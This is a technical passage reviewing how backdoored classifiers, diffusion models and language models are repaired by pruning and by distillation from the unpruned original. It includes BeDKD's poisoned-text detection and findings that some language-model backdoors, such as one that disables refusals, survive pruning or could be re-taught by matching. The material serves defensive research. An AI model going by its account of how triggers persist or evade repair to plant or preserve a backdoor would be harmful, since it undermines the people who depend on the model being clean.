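Classifiers make local damage easier to measure because every test image has a correct label. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured this damage for six repair methods, using the BadNets, WaNet and IAB attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. The methods were fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD, ANP, I-BAU and D3, which moves the final layer's weights away from their backdoored values while keeping clean performance high.

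Song and colleagues gave every repair clean data equal to 5% of the training set and ran each one three times with different samples. Each run produced several candidate models, for example after different numbers of passes. From those with an ASR of at most 10%, they chose the one with the highest overall accuracy. They looked at individual classes only after this step, so the damage they found was in models chosen by the usual selection rule.

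They define three losses, all in percentage points:

- The class-wise loss D_c is the accuracy on class c before the repair minus the accuracy after it, or zero if the class improved.
- The worst-class loss is the largest D_c.
- The tail loss is the average D_c over the worst-affected fifth of the classes, which means 2 classes in CIFAR-10 and 20 in CIFAR-100.

The table shows a selection of their results.

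| Dataset and attack | Repair | ASR left (%) | Change in overall accuracy | Tail loss | Worst-class loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | Fine-pruning | 2.2 | 0.00 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | ANP | 5.1 | −1.20 | 8.8 | 15.5 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | Fine-pruning | 3.7 | −0.55 | 6.5 | 16.0 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | ANP | 5.7 | −1.91 | 12.4 | 52.0 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | NAD | 0.9 | −8.98 | 22.0 | 30.3 |
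| CIFAR-100, WaNet | ANP | 2.3 | +2.20 | 4.3 | 16.7 |
| CIFAR-100, IAB | D3 | 0.05 | +0.72 | 11.1 | 25.0 |
| GTSRB, IAB | I-BAU | 0.9 | +0.69 | 6.6 | 25.2 |

After D3's repair on CIFAR-100, accuracy on one class had fallen by about 25 points. The usual measures did not show this loss, because overall accuracy had risen by 0.72 points and the backdoor was practically gone.

Average accuracy can hide large losses in individual classes. CIFAR-100 has 100 equally large classes, so a loss of 25 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 25/100 = 0.25 points. The 20 worst-affected classes lost an average of 11.1 points each, which lowered overall accuracy by 20 × 11.1/100 = 2.2 points. The other 80 classes must have added about 2.9 points to produce a net gain of 0.7. In the ANP case, the class that lost 52 points accounts for only 0.52 points of the overall fall of 1.91.

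A defender who checks only the attacker's target class will usually miss the class that the repair harms most. In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, the target class was never the worst affected. But when ANP was used on CIFAR-100 after the BadNets and WaNet attacks, the target class had the largest loss in every run, perhaps because the neurons that push triggered images towards that class also help to recognise its real members.

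Different repair methods also damaged mostly different classes. Song and colleagues compared each pair of methods' lists of worst-affected classes, dividing the number of classes on both lists by the number on at least one. The median was 0.22, compared with about 0.11 expected for two random lists of 20 out of 100 classes. The lists therefore agree somewhat, but too little to predict which classes a repair will damage.

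The pattern persisted with two other target classes, two other network designs, and attacks that leave the labels of poisoned images unchanged. Under those attacks, RNP lost 2.1 points overall and 13.8 on the worst class. Unequal class sizes don't explain the pattern. When Song and colleagues gave each traffic-sign class equal weight, average accuracy held steady or rose in 14 of 16 cases, and all 14 still had a tail loss.

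Some of the smaller losses may be due to chance, though, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. Suppose a repair does no systematic harm to any class, but in each class it turns about five right answers wrong and about five wrong answers right. The change in a class's accuracy then varies by about 3 points from chance alone. Across 100 classes, this produces a worst-class loss of about 8 points and a tail loss of about 4. Song and colleagues don't estimate these chance losses, and repeating the repair on the same test images doesn't remove them. Losses of 25 and 52 points are much too large to explain this way.

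None of the six methods trains a pruned model to match its unpruned original. NAD comes closest, but its teacher is a fine-tuned copy and its student is not pruned. Matching the original might protect individual classes better, because the training would penalise any change in a class that the clean samples include. The study is therefore a reason for caution about how people judge repairs, but it can't be used to estimate the damage from a repair that matches the original.

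### Different answers at equal accuracy

The same cancellation occurs at the level of single answers in compressed models that have no backdoor. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared published results for compressed language models with those of their originals across 1,707 model-test pairings. The share of questions whose answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 pairings, but in 128 of these they got different questions right.

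The model's probabilities can shift before any answer changes. Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *BEFORE THE FLIP*, studied models that answer questions about pictures. Storing each weight in 4 bits barely affected accuracy and changed 265 of 9,000 answers. But it could move the yes/no scores towards those the model gives when it receives an average in place of the picture's content, so the model may have relied less on the picture.

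In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) tested 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The share of changed top choices was close to the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The KL divergence, which Pang and colleagues use as their matching loss for classifiers, was a worse guide. When Felicio compared compressed copies across different models and texts, the copy with the lower KL divergence had more changed choices 11% of the time, compared with 1% for total variation.

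A few answers can change even without compression, so *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reruns the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and input orders and counts how many answers change. A defender could do the same and also count the changes in a copy that was fine-tuned but not pruned.

### Where the fidelity goes

A pruned network may be too small to reproduce everything the original did, and its errors can increase most on rare cases. *Compress and Compare* (2024) examined a network that decides whether a face has blond hair. After 99% of the network was pruned, errors rose 65% on faces labelled as not male and 146% on faces labelled as male, the rare group. Diff-Cleanse probably prunes too little for total capacity to be the limit.

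Which channels pruning removes may matter more. Jiang and colleagues consider a batch of 16 images enough for scoring, but a kind of image that makes up 1% of the data has an 85% chance of being absent from that batch. A channel that is mainly useful for that kind would then get a low clean score, and could be pruned if it also responded to the trigger.

At low noise levels, the clean samples cover few of the possible inputs, so the reference loss may not penalise the pruned model for losing the ability to generate a rare kind of image.

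Imperfect optimisation can keep a student from matching its teacher even when it has enough capacity and plenty of data. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues trained networks to copy teachers of the same design. A small student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images of handwritten digits, but a 56-layer student agreed on less than 80% of CIFAR-100 test images, even with 50,000 extra generated images for training. Matching the teacher more closely also lowered this student's accuracy, because the imperfect copy had been more accurate than the teacher.

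To find the cause, Stanton and colleagues checked whether students matched their teachers on the training images. A 20-layer student agreed with its teacher on 79% of them after 300 passes and on 83% after 5,000. The student could have matched its teacher perfectly by using the teacher's own weights, but training didn't find that solution.

They then started students from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. Training still got stuck when the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the mixture, but agreement on the training images approached 100% when they made up 37.5% or more. A lightly pruned model probably starts close enough to the reference to avoid getting stuck.

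But deleting channels disturbs a model differently from mixing in random weights. The 300-pass runs also processed about 60 times as many images as a Diff-Cleanse repair. Also, agreement on training images doesn't guarantee agreement on new ones.

Matching the original closely is probably worth the effort when samples are few. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that on small datasets, students that agreed more with their teachers also gained more from distillation, although agreement never reached 100%. Raw agreement, like SSIM, needs a baseline. Stanton and colleagues found that students trained to copy a different teacher often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did, because accurate models give many of the same answers.

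If poisoned training had already made the compromised reference model worse at drawing some kinds of face, a repaired model that matched it perfectly would keep that weakness, and every fidelity score would still be excellent.

Ordinary distillation can also lower accuracy on a model's weakest classes. *Teacher's pet* (2021) found that on ImageNet it did so on the ten worst classes for every teacher-student pair tested. In *What is Left After Distillation?* (2024), students took on more of their teachers' class biases as the temperature rose. A teacher that does badly on a class may still be usable if its probabilities closely match the true ones within each class, according to a bound in *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* (2022).

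### Measurements for judging a repair

A defender with few clean samples has trouble checking accuracy class by class. Singh gives the number of labelled test items needed to show that two models' accuracies differ by less than a margin m:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842)·√d / m)²

Here d is the share of items whose correctness changes. The formula assumes a true difference of zero, a 5% risk of wrongly declaring the models equivalent, and an 80% chance that the test succeeds. If 10% of items change and the margin is 2 points, the defender needs about 1,550 images. Checking each of 100 classes to the same standard would take 155,000. With only 100 images in total, the smallest margin the defender could expect to establish, even for overall accuracy, is about 8 points.

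Comparisons with the original need no labels, so they take less work than tests that do. *Importance-Aware OBS Pruning for Diffusion Models* (2026) calls for testing subgroups, individual objects and failure cases alongside average scores. The following measurements would cover most of the losses described here.

| Measurement | What it can reveal | What can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in noise estimates at each noise level, on unused clean images | Noise levels where the repaired model has drifted from the original | The effect on finished images, and kinds of image missing from the test set |
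| Same-seed images, scored against an independently trained or fine-tuned baseline | Changes in individual pictures | Whether a change is harmful, and rare kinds if the defender looks only at the mean |
| Counts and FID for each class, before and after repair | Classes that have become rarer or worse | Losses within a class, and very rare classes when there are few images |
| Recall or coverage against real images | Missing kinds that nobody thought to label, including those the original never produced | Kinds that have become much rarer but not vanished |
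| Worst-class and tail loss, for classifiers | Damage concentrated in a few classes | Small real losses, which look like chance when classes have few test images |
| Share of changed answers and total variation, for classifiers | Changes that cancel out in the accuracy | Whether a changed answer is an improvement, and errors that both models share |

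## Does the same repair work for language models?

Matching the unpruned original is already a standard way to restore a pruned language model. Developers use it when shrinking large models, so most of the evidence comes from models without backdoors. They also prune much more than a defender would want to, and repair the model with far more text than a defender is likely to have. Repair with little text still helps, but the model only partly regains its multi-step reasoning and its ability to answer factual questions.

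### The reference loss at each token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, compare the original's probabilities with the pruned model's at every position and average the results. With the KL divergence as the comparison, the reference loss for a text of l positions is

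(1/l)·Σ_k Σ_v p_k(v)·log(p_k(v)/q_k(v))

where p_k(v) is the original's probability for token v at position k, and q_k(v) is the pruned model's. Here is a made-up text of three positions, with a vocabulary of only three tokens, A, B and C.

| Position | Original (A, B, C) | Pruned (A, B, C) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.04 |
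| 3 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 1.19 |

At position 3, the sum is 0.9·log(0.9/0.2) + 0.05·log(0.05/0.7) + 0.05·log(0.05/0.1), or 1.35 − 0.13 − 0.03 = 1.19. The loss for the whole text is the average over its positions, 0.42, and 95% of it comes from position 3. Ordinary training uses only the token that came next, so the original model's probabilities are a steadier target, just as the original's noise estimates are in diffusion models.

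Real pruning damage is just as uneven. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (*ReCal*, 2026) removed a quarter of the weights of Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model with 8 billion weights, and compared the pruned model with the original on responses the original had written. The fifth of the tokens where the two models diverged most accounted for about 82% of the total divergence. Repair lowered the average divergence on those tokens from 2.11 to 0.63, but they still accounted for 69% of the remaining divergence.

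### The text decides what the repair covers

Ordinary language models have no built-in noise to turn one sample into many different inputs. A text of 1,000 tokens gives 1,000 comparisons, and they are the same ones on every pass. (Masked diffusion language models are an exception, because they learn to fill in hidden tokens, and hiding different tokens makes new inputs.)

In *ShortOPD*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed 9 of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct and repaired the pruned model by matching it to the original on a mixture of maths, code and general prompts. They then repeated the repair, leaving out one kind of prompt at a time but keeping the number of prompts and updates the same. Without maths prompts, the repaired model scored 8.0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 62.7% with the full mixture. Without code prompts, it scored 0.6% on the HumanEval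 programming test, compared with 43.9%. The pruned model had scored zero on HumanEval before repair, so matching on maths and general prompts restored almost none of its coding ability.

A defender therefore has to know what the model is for, because repairing a general assistant with 1,000 customer-service chats may leave it good at customer service but no longer able to program.

### Repair with billions of tokens

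NVIDIA's Minitron project established the method for large models. Muralidharan and colleagues started with Nemotron-4, which has 15.6 billion weights, and made 4-billion-weight models in several ways. The table compares them on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a passage, and MMLU, an exam with four options per question. All runs had equal compute. Running the original used some of it, so the models trained to match the original were trained on fewer tokens.

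| How the small model was made | Tokens | HellaSwag (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, ordinary training | 150 billion | 46.2 | 24.4 |
| Pruned, ordinary training | 150 billion | 50.9 | 24.6 |
| Pruned, matched to the original | 100 billion | 51.0 | 37.8 |
| Pruned in two stages, matched to the original | 100 billion | 52.0 | 42.5 |

With ordinary training, the pruned model stayed at chance on MMLU. All these runs used Nemotron-4's own training data, so the gain must come from the targets rather than from text the pruned model lacked. This suggests that a steadier target matters more here than in the small-sample diffusion examples.

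Muralidharan and colleagues also found that training the pruned model only to match the unpruned one worked better than adding the ordinary loss. Diff-Cleanse did not test this reference-only repair. Later NVIDIA models and *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), a compressed Polish model, also use the matching loss without true labels.

In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) extended the method to models whose training data NVIDIA didn't have. The table gives scores from both papers, with the unpruned model's score before the arrow.

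| Original | Pruned to | Weights removed | Tokens for matching | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4, 15.6 billion | 8.3 billion | 47% | 94 billion | 66.6 → 63.8 | 48.5 → 51.3 |
| Nemotron-4, 15.6 billion | 4.2 billion | 73% | 94 billion | 66.6 → 58.6 | 48.5 → 24.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 4.5 billion, narrower layers | 44% | 94 billion | 65.3 → 60.5 | 48.6 → 41.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 4.5 billion, half the layers | 44% | 94 billion | 65.3 → 58.7 | 48.6 → 16.8 |
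| Mistral NeMo, 12.2 billion | 8.4 billion | 31% | 380 billion | 69.0 → 69.5 | 56.4 → 58.5 |

The two Llama models are the same size and had the same amount of training, but the one with half the layers lost far more of its maths ability. This is mildly good news for defenders, because cutting channels or neurons, as Diff-Cleanse does, narrows layers without removing any.

For the Llama and Mistral models, Sreenivas and colleagues added a step called teacher correction. Before the matching, they fine-tuned the unpruned original on about 100 billion tokens of the new text. They had noticed that the original was a worse target to match on text from an unfamiliar source, perhaps because token frequencies differ there. Correction clearly improved the pruned model, and it worked about as well when they ran it alongside the matching. The original's test scores changed little.

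A defender with foreign text has the same problem on a much smaller scale. Correcting a compromised teacher would also resemble Neural Attention Distillation, which fine-tunes the teacher partly to weaken its backdoor. But teacher correction wasn't designed to weaken backdoors, and correcting the teacher on only a few thousand texts could easily damage it.

The successors use similar amounts of text. *Nemotron-H* (2025) describes cutting a model from 56 to 47 billion weights. Three candidates were each repaired with 7 billion tokens in a trial, and the one selected was then trained on 63 billion more. *Minitron-SSM* (2025) reports using 380 billion tokens to halve an 8-billion-weight model originally trained on 15 trillion. The base model in *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) needed about 480 billion tokens, including a final stage on texts half a million tokens long to restore its handling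 of long documents.

These amounts are small only compared with the original training. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), the fine-tuning defences get 1,000 clean samples. If each had 500 tokens, they would total half a million tokens, and the 63-billion-token repair of Nemotron-H would be 126,000 times as large. Sreenivas and colleagues also trained on 32 server nodes. The Minitron results show that the loss works, but they are little evidence of what it can do for a defender with one machine and a small collection of clean text.

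### Letting the original write the text

The unpruned original can write training text as well as score it. In *Self-Data Distillation for Recovering Quality in Pruned Large Language Models*, Thangarasa, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) give the original a question and its reference answer, and have it rewrite the answer in its own words. They keep the rewrite if it reaches the right result and use the reference answer otherwise. They then train the pruned model on this text in the ordinary way, without using the original's probabilities.

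They tested this on the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 50,000 maths examples. The average covers six tests, including GSM8K.

| Layers removed | Repair | Average (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 69.4 | 75.6 |
| 2 | None | 66.2 | 67.4 |
| 2 | Reference answers | 59.6 | 45.0 |
| 2 | Rewritten answers | 65.5 | 70.0 |
| 6 | None | 51.8 | 1.3 |
| 6 | Reference answers | 56.7 | 43.8 |
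| 6 | Rewritten answers | 63.3 | 66.6 |
| 10 | None | 46.4 | 0.0 |
| 10 | Reference answers | 47.6 | 15.4 |
| 10 | Rewritten answers | 55.9 | 44.6 |

The two-layer result matters most for a defender, because a defender hopes to make a small cut. Fine-tuning on the reference answers lowered the model's GSM8K score by 22 points, even though the answers were about maths. The answers were presumably correct, but their style differed from the model's own, and learning it disrupted abilities that the cut had left intact. Even fine-tuning on the rewritten answers left the average slightly below that of the unrepaired model. After a light cut, a defender should measure the damage before assuming that the model needs a repair.

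Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, train the pruned model on the original model's answers to a set of prompts, without any reference answers. The training uses low-rank adapters and fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics card. After removing a quarter of the layers from one Llama model, they restored it to about 91% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests. On tests that require written solutions, the best result for that model was about 63%.

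They then made the task as easy as they could by training all the weights on answers to GSM8K's own training questions. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, still well below its original 79.3%. Qwen reached 65.2%, compared with 89.4% originally, and Mistral reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

### Letting the pruned model write the text

Text generated by the original model also never contains the pruned model's mistakes, so the pruned model doesn't learn how to continue after one. In on-policy distillation, the pruned model generates a response to a prompt, the frozen original computes its own probabilities at each position of that response, and the pruned model is trained to match them, so the defender needs prompts but no answers.

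Zhang and colleagues compared this with the alternatives on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, again with 9 of its 36 layers removed. Another language model graded the summaries and factual answers from 1 to 10. The last column shows the results of extending the on-policy repair from one pass over the prompts to three.

| Test | Original | Pruned | Fine-tuned on reference answers | Matched on reference answers | Matched on its own text | Three passes |
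|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (%) | 88.1 | 1.1 | 25.9 | 29.3 | 62.7 | 72.7 |
| MATH-500, harder maths (%) | 89.4 | 1.6 | 9.4 | 9.6 | 42.0 | 55.2 |
| HumanEval (%) | 75.0 | 0.0 | 26.8 | 29.3 | 43.9 | 54.3 |
| Summaries (1–10) | 8.9 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| Factual questions (1–10) | 4.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Matching on fixed text, the closest equivalent of the Diff-Cleanse repair, did only slightly better than fine-tuning on most of these tests. The choice of text mattered more than the choice of loss function. The gap between fixed text and the model's own text was smaller when pruning narrowed layers instead of removing them. In that case, the average score over eight tests was 43.7 with fixed text and 51.5 with the model's own text, compared with 74.6 for the unpruned original.

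The on-policy repair took 8.5 hours on one machine with eight graphics cards. The pruned model generated about 250 million tokens during the repair, far fewer than Minitron's 94 billion. A defender with enough prompts could run the same repair.

A low reference loss can be misleading. Heavily pruned models tend to repeat themselves, and once a text has repeated a phrase many times, the original model also predicts further repetition. The average divergence was 0.0014 in repeated passages and 0.051 elsewhere, so the loss was lowest when the pruned model's output was worst. To avoid wasting training time on repetitive text, Zhang and colleagues shorten the responses early in training and lengthen them again as the repetition subsides.

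### Matching layer by layer

Some pruning methods do part of the repair while pruning. SparseGPT, for example, zeroes weights and adjusts the remaining ones so that each layer's output stays close to the original's on a small calibration set. The calibration text usually resembles prompts, but a reasoning model spends most of its time processing its own long solutions. In *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025) therefore match each layer's output to the original's on prompts and the model's own reasoning together.

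*Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) reports that calibration of this kind kept a pruned model within 1.9 points of the original on GSM8K without later training. On AIME, a much harder maths competition, accuracy fell from 49.5% to 35.5%. The paper concludes that better pruning matters more than better recovery. However, a defender might hesitate to use SparseGPT because it zeroes weights in place, which seemed to leave the backdoor easier to revive in diffusion models.

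Jiang, Zheng and colleagues also improve the pruning itself. They do a trial pruning, find the tokens where the pruned model diverges most from the original, and give those tokens more weight when they score the channels. Then they prune the original again using the new scores. Before pruning, Qwen3-8B scored 61.4% on AIME.

| Scoring of channels | After the cut | After training on the original's answers | After on-policy matching |
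|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (Wanda) | 2.2% | 36.8% | 41.7% |
| Weighted by damage | 25.7% | 45.8% | 48.5% |

The improved version also calibrates on the original model's responses instead of on prompts, so the weighting may not account for all of its gains. This version improved maths in seven of eight combinations of model and pruning method, but instruction following got worse in all eight. A backdoor defender could still try weighting the clean score towards the samples that a trial cut damages most, which might save channels that matter only for a few kinds of input.

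### What comes back and what doesn't

Multiple-choice performance recovers most easily, and summarization recovers nearly as well. Long reasoning recovers much less, for at least two reasons. The first is that pruned models have trouble stopping. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) describes models that reach the correct answer, then loop without giving it as their final answer. Zhang and colleagues found a related pattern after removing only four layers. Their model solved 49% of GSM8K problems on a single try, but found a correct answer to 91% of them in 64 tries. Much of the ability remained, and the repair only had to make correct answers more likely.

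Pruning can also damage arithmetic itself. Shrestha and colleagues gave pruned models sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer, so loops could not affect the score. Average accuracy fell from 72.5% to 29% after pruning and recovered to only 51.1%. One pruned model set up a word problem correctly but calculated 32 × 6 as 364. They also tested the Minitron model with half of Llama's layers. After 94 billion tokens of matching and a further round of training on self-written answers, it scored about half as high as the original on GSM8K.

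Facts seem to recover least. In Zhang and colleagues' table, the score for factual questions rose from the minimum of 1.0 to 2.2 after three passes, compared with 4.4 for the original model. That is about a third of the loss, while summaries recovered about nine tenths. This makes sense because a model can draw on the prompt to write a summary but has to recall facts from its weights, and a pruned model can't directly relearn a fact from text that never mentions it. None of these papers scores rare facts separately, but rare facts probably fare worse than common ones, for the same reason that rare kinds of image do.

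These cuts removed up to half of a model, so a defender who removes 1% or 2% should lose much less. But abilities may well fail in a similar order, and a short multiple-choice test is the check most likely to miss the damage.

### Removing a backdoor by distillation alone

Some defences for language models use the compromised model as a teacher without pruning anything. *BeDKD* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) protects text classifiers based on BERT, a small language model. The defender has 320 clean texts per class and the poisoned training set, which a Diff-Cleanse defender doesn't have. The method first looks for poisoned examples and then uses them in the repair.

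1. Copy the compromised model and fine-tune the copy on clean texts with deliberately wrong labels. A distillation term keeps the rest of its behaviour close to the original's. The copy forgets the normal task but still responds to the trigger.
2. Run both models on the training set. For each text, average the absolute differences between their class probabilities. If the average is below about 0.1, treat the text as poisoned.
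3. Make a second copy of the compromised model and train it to match the frozen original on the clean texts, using their true labels as well.
4. Train this copy to move away from the original on about 32 of the poisoned texts, by reversing the sign of the loss. Alternate steps 3 and 4 for 50 rounds.

In step 2, for example, the compromised model might assign probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 to a clean review, while the retrained copy assigns 0.10 and 0.90, an average difference of 0.85. On a triggered review, the compromised model might assign 0.99 and 0.01, and the retrained copy 0.96 and 0.04. The average difference is then only 0.03, so the method flags the review.

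Wu and colleagues tested six attacks, with triggers ranging from rare words to writing styles. The datasets were SST2 (film reviews), OLID (offensive posts) and AGnews (news topics).

| Dataset | ASR before → after (%) | Clean accuracy before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 96.0 → 1.8 | 90.3 → 90.6 |
| OLID | 97.8 → 1.3 | 80.6 → 82.0 |
| AGnews | 99.2 → 0.8 | 93.6 → 93.5 |

On SST2, the attack success rate stayed below 2% with 80 clean texts per class, though accuracy dropped to about 85% for two of the attacks. More clean text didn't always help. With 640 clean texts per class and the same 32 poisoned texts, the style attack still worked 10% of the time, apparently because the clean examples outweighed the poisoned ones. The OLID repair also worked when the clean texts came from a different hate-speech collection or were written by GPT-4o, though accuracy fell slightly with the GPT-4o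 texts.

A control experiment by Wu and colleagues bears more directly on repair by matching. They distilled from the compromised model on clean texts alone, and the average attack success rate on SST2 was still 93%. The student began as an exact copy of the teacher, including its backdoor, so the distillation term provided almost no training signal. The experiment shows that matching doesn't remove a backdoor, but it didn't test whether matching restores one after pruning.

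In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang and colleagues use distillation much as Elijah does for images, putting the reconstructed trigger in the student's prompt but not the teacher's. They weight triggered and clean prompts equally, need no answers to the prompts, and train only a low-rank adapter. Although this kind of model could provide many partly hidden inputs, they match the student to the teacher only on the first prediction, when the whole answer is still hidden.

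### Pruning the backdoor and then matching

A literature search found no work that prunes a language model to remove a backdoor and then repairs it by matching the unpruned original. The closest papers cover only part of this method. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) focuses on the pruning step. The fine-pruning baseline in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* prunes the module that connects images to text, then fine-tunes it on 1,000 clean samples without a teacher model.

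For language models, removing the backdoor by pruning may be harder than repairing the model afterward. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested five ways of pruning backdoored language models, from deleting attention heads to zeroing random weights. For a backdoor that stops the model from refusing harmful requests, structured pruning damaged the backdoor faster than it damaged general ability. Zeroing weights throughout the model reduced the attack success rate to about 2%, but MMLU accuracy fell to about 30%, close to guessing. A backdoor that changes the sentiment of the output survived pruning and sometimes grew stronger as the rest of the model got worse. None of these methods used a reconstructed trigger to choose what to remove, so a search like the one in Diff-Cleanse might do better.

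Matching also poses a risk for language models that rarely arises in diffusion models. Random noise almost never resembles an image trigger, but a text trigger can be an ordinary word or a common sentence structure that also appears in clean text. Suppose the trigger is a word that occurs once in 100,000 tokens. Half a million tokens of clean text would contain it about five times, and 94 billion would contain it about 940,000 times. If the word alone activates the backdoor, the unpruned model gives the attacker's response each time, and the reference loss trains the pruned model to copy it.

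A defender who has reconstructed the trigger can delete the texts that contain it. That won't work for a trigger such as a writing style, which has no fixed words to search for. For classifiers, the second step of BeDKD could serve as a filter, since it flags texts by how the model responds to them. The defender would have to adapt it for models that generate text and run it before the first round of matching.
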